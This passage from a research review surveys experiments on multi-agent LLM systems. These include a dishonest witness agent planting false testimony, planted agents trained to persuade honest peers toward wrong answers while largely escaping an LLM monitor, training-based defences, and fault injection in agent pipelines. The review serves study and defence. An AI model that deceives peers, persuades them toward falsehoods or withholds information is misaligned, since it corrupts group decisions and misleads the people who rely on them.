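The evidence that o3-mini withheld information is much weaker. In ordinary play it answered 94.6% of requests, and its notes almost never mentioned withholding. Its output fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when the software made requests automatically, a job o3-mini had been doing adequately. In that condition it also submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which it had every piece, a failure that did not involve sharing. The number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it, but the experiment did not test this.

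The question in the paper's title remains open. The researchers found almost no correlation between general ability and output ($r = 0.16$), but eight models are too few to rule one out, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable and the most cooperative. The prompt also listed each agent's revenue, which may have suggested a contest. Hiding the list, the public notices and the agents' own earlier notes raised o3's output by 22% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%, but both changes were within wide margins of error.

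### Facts that agents state but do not use

The secretary in HiddenBench could repeat only what agents had already disclosed, but its summaries raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17.3% to 71.3%. This suggests that in many of the failed discussions an agent had stated the important fact and the others had overlooked it, though the summaries may also have prompted agents to disclose more.

Chu and Shen gave a model the whole of a compressed table of 1,024 entries and asked it to look up single entries. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. When they allowed it eight times as much reasoning, it answered all 25 correctly.

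In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) posted every agent's testimony on a board that all agents could read, so that none could stay silent. Each of their 120 stories follows an object as five characters move it, and each agent knows only what its character saw. In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and back to the pantry. Amelia, Hannah and Lucas each move it once, and only Hannah and Lucas see the last move. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5, all released in 2026. They answered alone, answered again after reading the board, and then had three rounds of discussion.

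The researchers left one witness of the last move, here Hannah, out of the scoring and counted a success when at least three of the other four agents named the right place. No group succeeded before reading the board. When every agent was honest, 72.5% of groups succeeded by the end. Most of that gain came from reading the board, and discussion added 10.8 points. In another 22.5% of runs, no place won a majority. The testimony was always enough to determine the answer, so these groups failed to combine facts they had. The researchers had set the models to reason little or not at all, and Chu and Shen's result suggests that more reasoning might have helped.

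### False facts from an agent that others cannot check

In a second version of every story, Yan and colleagues made Hannah's agent lie. In the turnip story, it claimed that the turnip had gone back to the green bottle after the last real move. The other agents had not seen what Hannah had, whereas anyone who works out the problem can contradict a planted agent that only argues for a wrong answer. The table gives the outcome after three rounds, as a percentage of 360 runs.

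| Outcome | Everyone honest | One dishonest witness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true place | 72.5 | 14.2 |
| Majority for the false place | 4.4 | 43.3 |
| No majority for any place | 22.5 | 42.2 |

The fall from 72.5% to 14.2% overstates the agents' mistakes. When the witness lies, the testimony by design fits two accounts, one in which Hannah is unreliable and one in which Lucas is, so an agent that answers "unknown" is reasoning correctly. The clear errors are the false majorities, which were about ten times as common as in the honest runs.

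Agents also favored the false account. In the last round, the three agents who had not seen the final move referred to both witnesses about equally often, but 70.7% of their messages adopted the false account and 25.4% the true one. Lucas's report was on the board and in the discussion, but most agents set it aside. The most damaging lie was an invented extra move. An agent could easily take it for newer information because it does not contradict Lucas, who saw the turnip reach the pantry but could not know that it stayed there.

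In a test with GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion began. When it left without testifying, the other four agents still found the truth in 93 of 120 stories, so they had enough evidence without it. When it left false testimony behind, their success rate fell by 46.7 points, to nearly as low as when the witness stayed and argued for the lie. In the last round, 273 honest agents still cited the false testimony and 197 adopted it. By then, agents were repeating it from each other's messages as well as from the board.

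Yan and colleagues also added three observers who had seen none of the events. Observers who only read the finished discussion reached a true majority in 32 runs and a false one in 18, compared with 31 and 51 for the participants. When the observers joined the discussion instead, false majorities in the combined group fell by 90%, but true majorities also fell. The observers cited both accounts and rarely adopted either, which is reasonable when the testimony fits both.

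A group can also accept a false fact and still answer correctly, if the question does not depend on that fact. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split medical and disaster-response evidence among agents, gave one agent misleading evidence and added false facts to the shared information. Averaged over GPT, Gemini and Qwen models, groups answered 64.7% of questions correctly, scored 43.1% on reconstructing the facts and identified the misled agent 14.3% of the time. Of the broader treatment plans based on records that still contained errors, 43% were inconsistent with plans based on the correct facts.

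Even when all the evidence was true, splitting it among agents lowered the reconstruction score by about 34% compared with having all the facts in one place, while answer accuracy fell by only 7 to 12%.

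## Experiments with one planted agent that argues for a wrong answer

To test whether one bad member can mislead a group, researchers plant an agent in a debate. The planted agent is a live model told or trained to defend a wrong answer, while the other agents try to answer correctly. Researchers measure the damage as the drop in the honest agents' accuracy compared with an all-honest group.

A planted agent can respond to the other agents, which a scripted peer cannot do. It has no evidence beyond what the other agents have, unlike the dishonest witness in Yan and colleagues' stories.

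### Early measurements

An early version of the experiment comes from Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*. Groups of three agents debated for three rounds on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. The researchers assigned one agent a wrong answer and reminded it after every round to keep it. They measured two changes between the first round and the last:

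$$\Delta Acc = Acc_{T-1} - Acc_0 \qquad \Delta Agr = Agr_{T-1} - Agr_0$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $Acc_t$ is the accuracy of the majority vote in round $t$, and $Agr_t$ is the share of the other agents that give the planted agent's answer. Accuracy can also fall because agents confuse each other, so a fall is better evidence of persuasion when agreement with the planted agent rises at the same time. The table shows averages over the four subjects, in percentage points.

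| Model | Change in the vote's accuracy | Change in agreement with the planted agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −24 | +36 |
| Llama 3 8B | −19 | +39 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −13 | +24 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −11 | +19 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | −8 |

GPT-4o agents moved away from the planted answer, while agents running on the other models moved toward it. The planted agent apparently ran on the same model as its peers, so each row reflects both how well a model persuades and how well it resists persuasion.

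The planted agent also voted. In a group of three, the planted answer won two to one if one honest agent switched to it, so the vote's accuracy could fall further than the honest agents' accuracy. Compared with fully honest groups, accuracy fell by between 10% and almost 40% for the vote and by up to 30% for individual agents.

Longer debates did not help. Agents that had switched to the wrong answer kept it, even in debates of nine rounds. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall, partly because the planted agent's vote counted for less, but their accuracy dropped from round to round about as much as in smaller groups. Warning the honest agents that a peer might try to mislead them helped most models but not all.

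Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in *When collaboration fails*. One planted agent lowered a group's accuracy by 10 to 40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents, rounds or simple warnings did not reliably prevent this. Letting agents use retrieved documents could make the problem worse, because it made flawed arguments look more credible even when the retrieval was poor.

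These ranges do not show why a planted agent succeeds. It could succeed because it never changes its answer, because it argues well, or because it runs on a stronger model than its peers.

### An answer that never changes

A planted agent can persuade its peers but never changes its own answer, so its exchanges with them can spread the error but not correct it. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) studies such agents with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a formula from sociology in which people partly hold on to their first opinion while adjusting to others. Researchers also study the influence of committed minorities in much larger populations.

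*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleanest estimate of the effect of a fixed wrong answer without a skilled advocate. Three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B debated 400 MMLU-Pro questions with one planted agent, three times per question. The honest agents got 68.9% of the questions right when nobody attacked them and 61.0% right when an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model defended a fixed wrong answer. The drop of about 8 points includes the effect of the model's simple arguments, so the fixed answer alone may have lowered accuracy by less.

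Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, found that the harm a planted agent does depends on the honest agents. Their groups had three agents and five rounds, and all three agents ran on the same model. For questions that every honest agent first answered correctly, the researchers measured how often at least one honest agent was wrong at the end. On difficult mathematics problems, planting an agent raised this rate from 13.6% to 30.8% for Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 8.7% to 9.1% for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. On university-level science problems, GPT-4.1's rate rose from 0.4% to 7.3%.

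The change for GPT-4.1 in mathematics was small because larger changes on individual problems roughly cancelled out. In some debates, the planted agent kept its peers from correcting a wrong answer. In others, it kept them from changing a right answer to a wrong one, which GPT-4.1 agents sometimes did when they were all honest.

An agent can hold a nearly fixed position without a hidden goal. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* had three honest models debate what was wrong with plants in photographs. Grok-4.20 revised only 1.3% of its verdicts and was among the least accurate of the three, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok-4.20's reasoning for 324 of its own changes. Qwen-VL cited GPT-4.1 for 882 changes, so stubbornness was not the only source of influence. These counts depend on how often the models disagreed, and they rely on the models' own accounts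 of why they changed.

### Better arguments for the same wrong answer

Ju and colleagues then compared the ordinary model with planted agents that other researchers had designed to persuade, and with one they had trained themselves. The agent they trained defended the same assigned wrong answers as the ordinary model, so the difference in results between these two comes from what they wrote.

| Planted agent | Honest agents' accuracy (%) |
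|---|---|
| None | 68.9 |
| Ordinary model | 61.0 |
| Method of Amayuelas and colleagues | 57.8 |
| Method of Kraidia and colleagues | 56.4 |
| Strongest earlier trained persuader | 42.8 |
| Newly trained persuader | 25.4 |

The newly trained agent's arguments lowered the honest agents' scores by 35.6 points more than the ordinary model's did. They were good only in the sense of being persuasive, since all of them supported a wrong answer. The planted agent's model had 4 billion parameters and its targets had 9 billion, so a smaller model can mislead larger ones. The strongest earlier persuader had only 3 billion, which may explain a little of the gap between it and the new agent.

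The researchers had told one of the three honest agents to be suggestible, which makes them look weaker than an ordinary group would be. That cannot explain most of the damage, though, because even if the suggestible agent had got every question wrong, the other two would have averaged only 38%.

The trained agent also reduced accuracy on four sets of questions not used in training, by about as much as on MMLU-Pro. A separate language model read the transcripts to find the planted agent. It correctly named the agent in only 13.0% of debates, and it wrongly accused an agent in 20.5% of the debates that had no planted agent.

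The same researchers used a different game to test other models and communication patterns. Three honest agents started at random positions between 0 and 20 and had ten rounds to agree on one position, while a planted agent tried to keep them apart. The honest agents agreed in 45.8% of games without interference and 14.0% with a trained planted agent. That agent was the strongest attacker against four of the six honest models tested, but it was ineffective against Gemma-3-12B and when it could exchange messages with only one other agent. The game measures failure to agree rather than wrong answers.

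Amayuelas and colleagues found a smaller effect of argument quality in 2024. On questions about common misconceptions, better arguments turned GPT-4o's gain of 2.6 points into a loss of 5 points and increased GPT-3.5's loss from 25.6 to 32.4 points. Models that resist a simple planted agent may still be swayed by a more persuasive one, so the early result for GPT-4o is weak evidence that capable models are safe.

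### A judge between a fact and a falsehood

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, removed the group and the repeated rounds. One agent explained the correct answer to a question about a common misconception, and another defended a false answer. A third agent, running on the same model, read both explanations once, chose between them and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. One question was which Spanish football club plays in black and white and helped to found the national league. The truthful agent named Real Union, and its opponent named Real Madrid.

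The simplest measure is the share of questions on which the judge chooses the falsehood. Agarwal and Khanna also give each question a weight $c_i$ for the judge's confidence in its choice:

$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{judge chooses the falsehood}]\;c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

$c_i$ is the stated confidence, rescaled to a maximum of 1, multiplied by the probability that the model itself gives to its choice. For a judge that is wrong about one question in four, the measure is 25% if it is equally confident about all of them, and 40% if it is twice as confident about its mistakes as about its correct choices.

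The study tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, with limits on the explanations ranging from 30 to 300 words. Most judges made the fewest confident mistakes at 90 to 120 words. Very short explanations may not contain enough facts to settle a question, and long ones leave more room for rhetoric. Above 120 words, Mistral 7B's judge did worse again as the explanations grew, while Phi-4 14B's errors stayed low. Phi-4 was also nearly as confident in its mistakes as in its correct choices, so those mistakes would be hard to catch by looking at confidence.

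It is unclear how much of this was persuasion. The researchers told the truthful agent to be neutral and concise and its opponent to be forceful and emotional, so the two explanations differed in style as well as truth. A truthful agent allowed to argue forcefully might have done better. The false answers were also common human misconceptions. The judge might have chosen some of them without reading either explanation, and the experiment has no control for this.

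Models that reason at length before answering may respond differently. *Disagreements in Reasoning (2025)* found that such models held their initial views more firmly, and that showing their reasoning to other agents made them much more persuasive, which would help a planted agent as well as an honest one. But Ko and colleagues found that a reasoning model making the final decision was about as easily swayed by dishonest peers as other models were. The two studies used different tasks and models, so it is unclear whether reasoning protects an agent.

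### One strong model against several weak ones

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the effect of model strength without a planted agent. In more than 2,500 debates, agents argued for or against a position on five contested subjects, such as basic income and the death penalty, and a neutral agent running on GPT-4o chose the more persuasive side after each of three turns. The researchers varied the number of agents on each side and whether those agents ran on a larger or smaller model from the same company, such as Claude 3 Sonnet or Claude 3 Haiku.

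The table gives the percentage of turns in which the neutral agent chose the first side. Because the neutral agent had leanings of its own, each figure is the average for a line-up and its mirror image, in which the two sides swap positions.

| Line-up | First side chosen (%) |
|---|---|
| Two agents against one, same model | 64 |
| One larger model against one smaller | 67 |
| Two larger models against one smaller | 79 |
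| One larger model against two smaller | 62 |

One agent on a larger model beat two on a smaller one in most turns. In the researchers' statistical analysis, model size explained more than twice as much of the variation in the neutral agent's choices as the number of agents did. The advantage of numbers may be even weaker than this suggests, because the neutral agent apparently had to pick the most persuasive speaker, and a random choice among three speakers would favour the side with two of them 67% of the time. If so, the 64% in the first row is no evidence that having more agents makes a side more persuasive, whereas the larger model's 62% against two opponents is well above the 33% expected by chance.

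The neutral agent sided with the majority more often when the researchers increased that majority to four to one and eight to one. The effect was stronger when the debaters ran on GPT-3.5-turbo than when they ran on GPT-4o-mini.

These subjects have no agreed right answer, so the study measures which side GPT-4o found persuasive, not whether an agent abandoned a correct answer. The result matters for planted agents because a strong model that is honestly mistaken could lead weaker peers to the same error. But a model does not have to be strong to persuade others, since Ju and colleagues found that training made a small model far more persuasive to larger ones.

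### Groups of different models

Mixing models may reduce shared mistakes, but it also gives an attacker another way to attack the group. Nilayam and colleagues measured both effects by changing one agent in a group of three. The original group had three copies of one model. In the other two versions, an agent running on a second model replaced one copy. That agent was honest in one version and planted in the other.

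Nilayam and colleagues mainly measure the share of changed answers that end up wrong, including changes from one wrong answer to another. For Llama-3.1-70B on difficult mathematics, this share was 89% among three copies of the model, 35% with an honest outsider and 90% with a planted one. By this measure, the planted outsider seems to do almost no harm compared with the original group, and they conclude that the harm is mainly the loss of the improvement an honest outsider would have brought.

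That conclusion understates the harm, because the measure does not account for how often agents change their answers. Llama agents changed 12.3% of their answers in the original group and 44.2% with a planted outsider. The next table therefore uses the published rates to calculate the changes in the first exchange as a percentage of all the honest agents' answers.

| Honest agents and test | Third agent | Changed and ended wrong | Changed and ended right |
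|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, difficult mathematics | Same model | 11.0 | 1.3 |
| | Honest outsider | 14.8 | 27.3 |
| | Planted outsider | 39.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1, difficult mathematics | Same model | 13.2 | 4.7 |
| | Honest outsider | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| | Planted outsider | 13.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama with 1 billion parameters, school mathematics | Same model | 32.0 | 6.1 |
| | Honest outsider | 32.1 | 10.8 |
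| | Planted outsider | 42.2 | 6.4 |

An honest outsider helped mainly by correcting wrong answers. An outsider planted to argue for a wrong answer did substantial harm to both Llama models and very little to GPT-4.1. For Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy at the end of the debate was 42% in the original group, 71% with the honest outsider and 22% with the planted one.

These figures bear on whether someone who cannot check an outsider's intentions should add it. If $b$ is the gain from an honest outsider and $p$ the loss from a planted one, adding the outsider helps on average as long as the probability that it is planted stays below

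$$q^* = \frac{b}{b+p}$$

The threshold for Llama-3.1-70B is 98% with Nilayam and colleagues' measure and 29/(29 + 20), or about 59%, with final accuracy. Even with the lower threshold, adding an outsider is worthwhile in most circumstances, but this assumes that every question matters equally. An attacker could behave honestly on most questions and mislead the group only on the important ones.

In the groups of Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1, the outsider was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that was probably better at mathematics than the agents it joined. The gain may therefore come from adding a stronger model rather than from mixing model families. The experiment had no outsider of equal ability, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

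An honest agent that runs a different model can also help a group that has a planted agent. Nilayam and colleagues kept a planted copy of Llama-3.1-70B in the group and replaced one of the two honest copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b. Among questions that both honest agents first answered correctly, the share where at least one ended up wrong fell from 30.8% to 6.1%. For GPT-4.1, the share fell from 9.1% to 5.4% in mathematics and from 7.3% to 2.6% in science.

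Some of this improvement would occur even if the outsider had no influence on anyone, because the outsider is one of the honest agents in the mixed group, and the rate falls if gpt-oss-120b is better at keeping its own right answers. The results show that a mixed group loses fewer right answers, but they don't show how much better the remaining Llama agent resists the planted agent.

The planted agents in this study were also fairly simple. They were told to defend a wrong answer to a problem whose solution the others could check, and four variations of the attack made no consistent difference. Nobody has tested the mixed groups against an agent trained to persuade, and Ju and colleagues used copies of one model for all their honest agents. It is therefore unknown whether an honest agent running a different model would offer similar protection against their trained persuader.

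### Training honest agents to resist

Ju and colleagues first tried three existing defences, which filter or discount messages that look suspicious or unreliable. These defences raised the honest agents' accuracy under attack from 25.4% to between 32.3% and 46.1%, still far below the 68.9% they reached without an attack.

Training the honest agents worked much better. The researchers collected situations in which the planted agent had pressured an honest one and sampled several replies to each. They then trained the honest model to prefer replies that kept to the answer the honest agent had given in a debate without an attack.

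| Honest agents | No planted agent | Newly trained persuader | Strongest earlier persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.9 | 25.4 | 42.8 |
| After training | 71.3 | 68.8 | 68.1 |

The training removed nearly all the damage from both persuaders, including the earlier one, whose messages were not used in it. This is evidence that the agents learned something more general than how to recognise one attacker's style. Accuracy without an attack did not fall.

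The researchers did not retrain the planted agent against the improved agents. An attacker who did might recover part of the effect.

The training might also make agents too unlikely to change their answers, because it rewards an agent for keeping the answer it gave when there was no attack, whether or not that answer was right. Ordinary accuracy rose slightly, which is reassuring, but the honest agents in those debates all ran on the same model and had few new corrections to offer each other. The Llama agents that gained 29 points from an honest outsider did so by giving up wrong answers. Testing the trained agents alongside a stronger honest peer would show whether they still accept such corrections.

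## Experiments that put an error into a chain or team of agents

A planted agent keeps arguing for its error, but many errors spread without any agent arguing for them. An agent may misread a document or receive an incomplete message, and later agents then build on the mistake. To study such errors, researchers use fault injection, a method from software engineering. They run a task, run it again with one deliberate error at a known point, and compare the results.

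### A wrong date followed to the final report

Suppose a client asks three agents when a bridge is due for its 25-year inspection. A research agent finds that the bridge opened in 2004, an analyst agent works out the dates, and a writer agent produces the report. In the clean run, the writer agent reports that the bridge is 22 years old in 2026 and due for inspection in 2029. In the second run, the experimenter changes 2004 to 2001 in the research agent's message and changes nothing else.

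The analyst calculates that the bridge is 25 years old and that the inspection is due this year, and the writer repeats both claims. One wrong date has produced three wrong claims and one wrong report, so the measured damage depends on which of these the experimenter counts. If the analyst can open the research agent's source, it may notice the mistake. If it can see only the message, checking the arithmetic will not reveal the mistake, because the client's question does not contain the opening year. If the client had asked only whether the bridge was open by 2010, the report would contain a wrong date and still give the right answer.

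The clean run is necessary because a team can also fail without any fault. A common measure is retention, the accuracy with the fault divided by the accuracy without it:

$$R = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

A retention of 1 means that the fault did not reduce the team's performance. The ratio is not very informative for a team that solves few problems even without the fault, because such a team has little to lose. Fault injection measures the damage an error does once it has occurred, but not how often errors occur in real use, which researchers study by observing working systems.

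### Whether later agents can recompute the item

An agent that can see a mathematics question can redo the calculation. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used this to test what allows a pipeline to recover in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. They define re-derivability as the extent to which an agent can rebuild what it needs from the original problem.

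In their pipeline, four agents in turn extracted the information, set up the calculation, computed it and formatted the answer. In the strict version, each agent after the first saw only its predecessor's message. The researchers put a bogus step and a wrong value into the first agent's message. They then repeated the run, this time showing the original problem to one, two or all three of the later agents. They also ran each version without these errors.

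The table gives the percentage of 120 GSM-Hard problems that each model solved. The figures with the fault follow from the published retention ratios.

| Model | One direct call | Strict pipeline, no fault | Strict pipeline, fault | Problem restored, no fault | Problem restored, fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3 | 56.7 | 20.8 | 86.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | 69.2 | 20.0 | 80.8 | 57.5 |
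| Phi-4 | 77.5 | 83.3 | 19.2 | 82.5 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |

In the strict pipeline, the fault made the first three models fail on between 63% and 77% of the problems they would otherwise have solved. Showing the problem again to all the later agents cut that loss to about 30%. The strict Llama pipeline solved so few problems that the researchers could not detect any loss from the fault.

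To test whether the restored problem helped only by making the prompt longer, the researchers replaced its words with blanks. Qwen3-14B then solved only 22% as many problems as the fault-free pipeline did with the full problem. This share rose steadily to 69% as more words became visible, so the agents needed the problem's content.

Most of the gain came from the agent directly after the fault. Restoring the problem to that agent raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy under the fault from 20.8% to 53.3% and added about 60 tokens to a pipeline that used about 918. Also restoring it to the next agent raised accuracy to 60.0%, and restoring it to the last agent added nothing. Fault-free accuracy improved too, so the retention ratio did not rise. Bu and colleagues' claim that the later two agents gained nothing is true only of that ratio.

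That improvement complicates the result because splitting the task had already damaged the healthy Qwen3-14B pipeline. Restoring the problem raised accuracy by 30 points without the fault and 39 points with it, a difference that could be chance. A three-stage version of the pipeline gives clearer evidence. With Qwen3-14B, seeing the problem again raised the faulty pipeline's accuracy by 43 points but did not improve the healthy one.

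Agents that could recompute the answer did not always ignore the wrong value. Replacing the faulty message with meaningless filler of the same length raised Phi-4's solve rate by 24 points. It lowered Qwen3-14B's by 19 points, so Qwen3-14B was apparently still using something in the faulty message.

An extra agent that inspects the work also needs to see the original problem. With the fault present, accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher when the inspector could see the problem than when it could not. For the two Qwen models, adding an inspector without the problem did not change whether any answer was right. In pipelines without the fault, such an inspector lowered Phi-4's accuracy by 19 points and Llama's by 13. Giving agents every earlier message did not make up for the missing problem, since those messages also contain the wrong value.

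None of the pipelines reliably beat a single direct call to the model. If every agent can be given the whole problem, a pipeline may therefore be unnecessary, at least for problems that fit in one prompt. The study also used only one kind of fault. On other kinds of reasoning, this fault did great damage when agents had to track a changing situation and very little when the answer was one of two options, since a wrong step can only change such an answer to the other option.

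### Faults at different points in the workflow

An agent cannot recompute a search result or a tool reading if the message carrying it never arrives. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied message failures in more than 29,000 runs, covering 100 tasks, three model configurations, and sequential, hierarchical and flat teams. Their software intercepted messages between agents and dropped, delayed, duplicated or damaged them.

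They disrupted the workflow at three points and compared how the teams performed. The last column gives the flat team's lead in task success over the other two teams.

| Disrupted message | What it carries | Flat team's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Action request | Instructions or a request to use a tool | Under 0.7 |
| Observation | A result from a tool or the environment | Under 0.7 |
| Evidence handoff | Results for the agent that checks or decides | 66.5 to 66.6 if lost, 41.3 to 42.3 if corrupted |

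Flat teams did better than the others mainly when the deciding agent could still get the evidence another way. On administrative tasks, flat teams succeeded in 94.4% to 100% of runs after losing a handoff, while the other teams always failed. When the fault affected an observation instead, the other teams succeeded in 34.7% to 75.9% of runs, perhaps because an agent that receives no result can call the tool again.

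Across all the faults, flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of runs, sequential teams in 3.3% and hierarchical teams in 3.2%. These averages depend on where the researchers placed the faults. The teams hardly differed at two of the three places, so a gap of about 50 percentage points probably means that most of the faults struck handoffs. It is clearer that the layout mattered more than the model. Switching to a flat team rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued 0.2% to 4.5%.

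Of the 8,335 failed runs with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share was 76.2% when part of the message was missing, because a shortened message can still read as a normal one. A checking agent may accept it without knowing that evidence is missing. The bridge report would fail this way if the research agent's message had lost a line saying that engineers rebuilt the bridge in 2015.

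### Predicting how far an error travels

In both studies, the researchers had to run the whole team to see an error's effect. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to predict the final effect from measurements of individual agents. Their method, REPA, starts with matched runs, with and without the injected error. Another language model compares each agent's input and output across these runs and scores the differences on a scale from 0 to 1 for four kinds of error: factual mistakes, hallucination (invented content), unfaithfulness to the source, and irrelevance.

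REPA then estimates two things for each agent $v$. One is how the injected error and the changes in other agents' messages, collected in $f_v$, alter what the agent reads. The other is how the agent's output changes in response:

$$x_v^{\text{in}} = A_v f_v \qquad x_v^{\text{out}} = M_v\, x_v^{\text{in}}$$

$A_v$ and $M_v$ are tables of coefficients, because one kind of error can turn into another. In a simplified chain with a single kind of error, each agent has one number, which is below 1 if it reduces the change and above 1 if it enlarges it. If three agents have responses of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2, an injected change of 0.8 reaches the end as

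$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 1.2 \approx 0.43$$

The last agent amplifies the error, although the chain as a whole reduces it. When an agent reads the outputs of several others, REPA adds the contributions along every route.

The study covered six workflows: a sequence, a parallel vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a loop with feedback and a mesh. The agents ran on three Qwen models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. REPA's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured response, compared with 0.47 for direct regression. Following an error from agent to agent therefore ranked the set-ups by their sensitivity to it more accurately than direct regression did.

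The score behind that ranking measures how much the final text changes, not how likely the team is to fail, and a large change in wording may leave the answer intact. The researchers fitted the coefficients separately for each workflow, so the result better supports predictions about new questions in a known workflow than about a new workflow. They also tested giving retrieved evidence to the agent REPA picked out. Accuracy averaged 19 points higher than without retrieval, with 16% more tokens, though retrieval at any agent would presumably have produced some of that gain.

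REPA treats each agent as having its own response to errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) instead fits an epidemic-style model to the spread of an error through the whole group.

### Honest agents that read a false passage

Every agent in a debate sees the question, but an error can enter through something that only some of them have read. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave none, one, two or all of three agents a false passage that supported a wrong answer. The agents treated the passage as ordinary background, and none of them intended to deceive. The questions tested common sense, moral judgment and factual knowledge, and the agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B.

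Reading a relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 points. Irrelevant passages and filler usually lowered it by 6 points at most, so the extra text was not the main cause of the drop. Rewriting the false claim as a rumour, propaganda or clickbait made little difference.

To measure what the debate added, the researchers compared it with a majority vote among three separate answers from the same model, with the passage included in the same number of prompts. A vote gives some protection when only one of three agents reads the passage, because the other two can outvote it. Debate was never significantly better than this vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models, since the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others.

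When two or all three agents had read the passage, debate beat the vote by up to 24 points. GLM and GPT-OSS benefited on every set of questions, and Llama on only some. The comparison has no control in which agents reconsider their answers without peers, so some of this gain may have come from the extra turns in a debate and not from the peers.

Misinformed agents disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases at the start of the debate, compared with 7% to 39% for agents without the passage. When agents disagreed, the uninformed ones adopted a misinformed agent's answer no more often than another dissenter's. This comparison puts the misinformed agent at a slight disadvantage, because an uninformed dissenter usually had the right answer. Still, it suggests that the false passage spread mainly by creating more disagreements in which an agent could switch, rather than by making the misinformed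 agents unusually persuasive.

The debates used only passages that two judging models had confirmed as misleading. On moral questions, these passages lowered a single agent's accuracy by 57 to 81 points, while the full set of passages lowered it by 27 to 43, so an ordinary mistake in a document would probably do less harm. A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points when agents decided by voting, and it did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true.

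### Errors that shrink along a chain

Other researchers have found that errors fade as agents pass work along. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. Each agent saw the original prompt and all the earlier responses, then wrote an updated response. In these runs, the models made the errors themselves.

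The researchers split every response into single claims and scored each between 0 (supported) and 1 (hallucinated). They define amplification as the average score of the last agent's response divided by that of the first:

$$\mathcal{A}_L = \frac{h_L}{h_1} = \frac{0.272}{0.422} \approx 0.644$$

In three-agent chains, the hallucination score fell by about 36%. Factual accuracy, measured separately, also fell, from 78.9% to 76.9%. If the later agents had mainly been correcting mistakes, accuracy should have risen.

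One possible reason is the way the score is calculated. It depends partly on how closely a claim resembles an entry in a list of reference facts, so a true claim missing from the list can count as doubtful. An agent that deletes unusual details or rewrites a response in more standard wording lowers the score without correcting anything. The score is also an average over claims, so it can improve when a response gains safe claims but keeps its errors. Given the accuracy figures, the result is better read as a drop in unsupported claims than as a gain in truth.

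### Two meanings of amplification

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, report that errors grew by a factor of 4.4 to 17.2, depending on how the team was organised. They gave single agents and four kinds of team the same total reasoning budget and compared them on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software repair, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

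The paper defines two amplification factors. The task-level factor compares the share of tasks that a team fails with the share that a single agent fails. If $P$ is the share of tasks solved and $E = 1 - P$, then

$$A_e^{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}}$$

Kim and colleagues put this factor at about 1.1 to 1.3. The figures of 4.4 to 17.2 are for the trace-level factor, which they describe as the extra computational work that arises from coordination failures between agents. They estimate it from the tokens in each run's records but give no formula.

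The table shows their average success rates and trace-level factors, with a task-level factor worked out from those averages.

| Organisation | Tasks solved (%) | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent: agents work apart and the software joins their outputs | 37.0 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized: agents debate | 47.7 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
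| Centralized: a lead agent directs and checks the others | 46.3 | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid: a lead agent, with some messages between the others | 45.2 | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The calculated task-level factors are slightly below the published range, perhaps because Kim and colleagues averaged the ratios differently. By either set of factors, the teams failed about as often as single agents or somewhat more often. The debating teams solved slightly more tasks than single agents despite a trace-level factor of 7.8.

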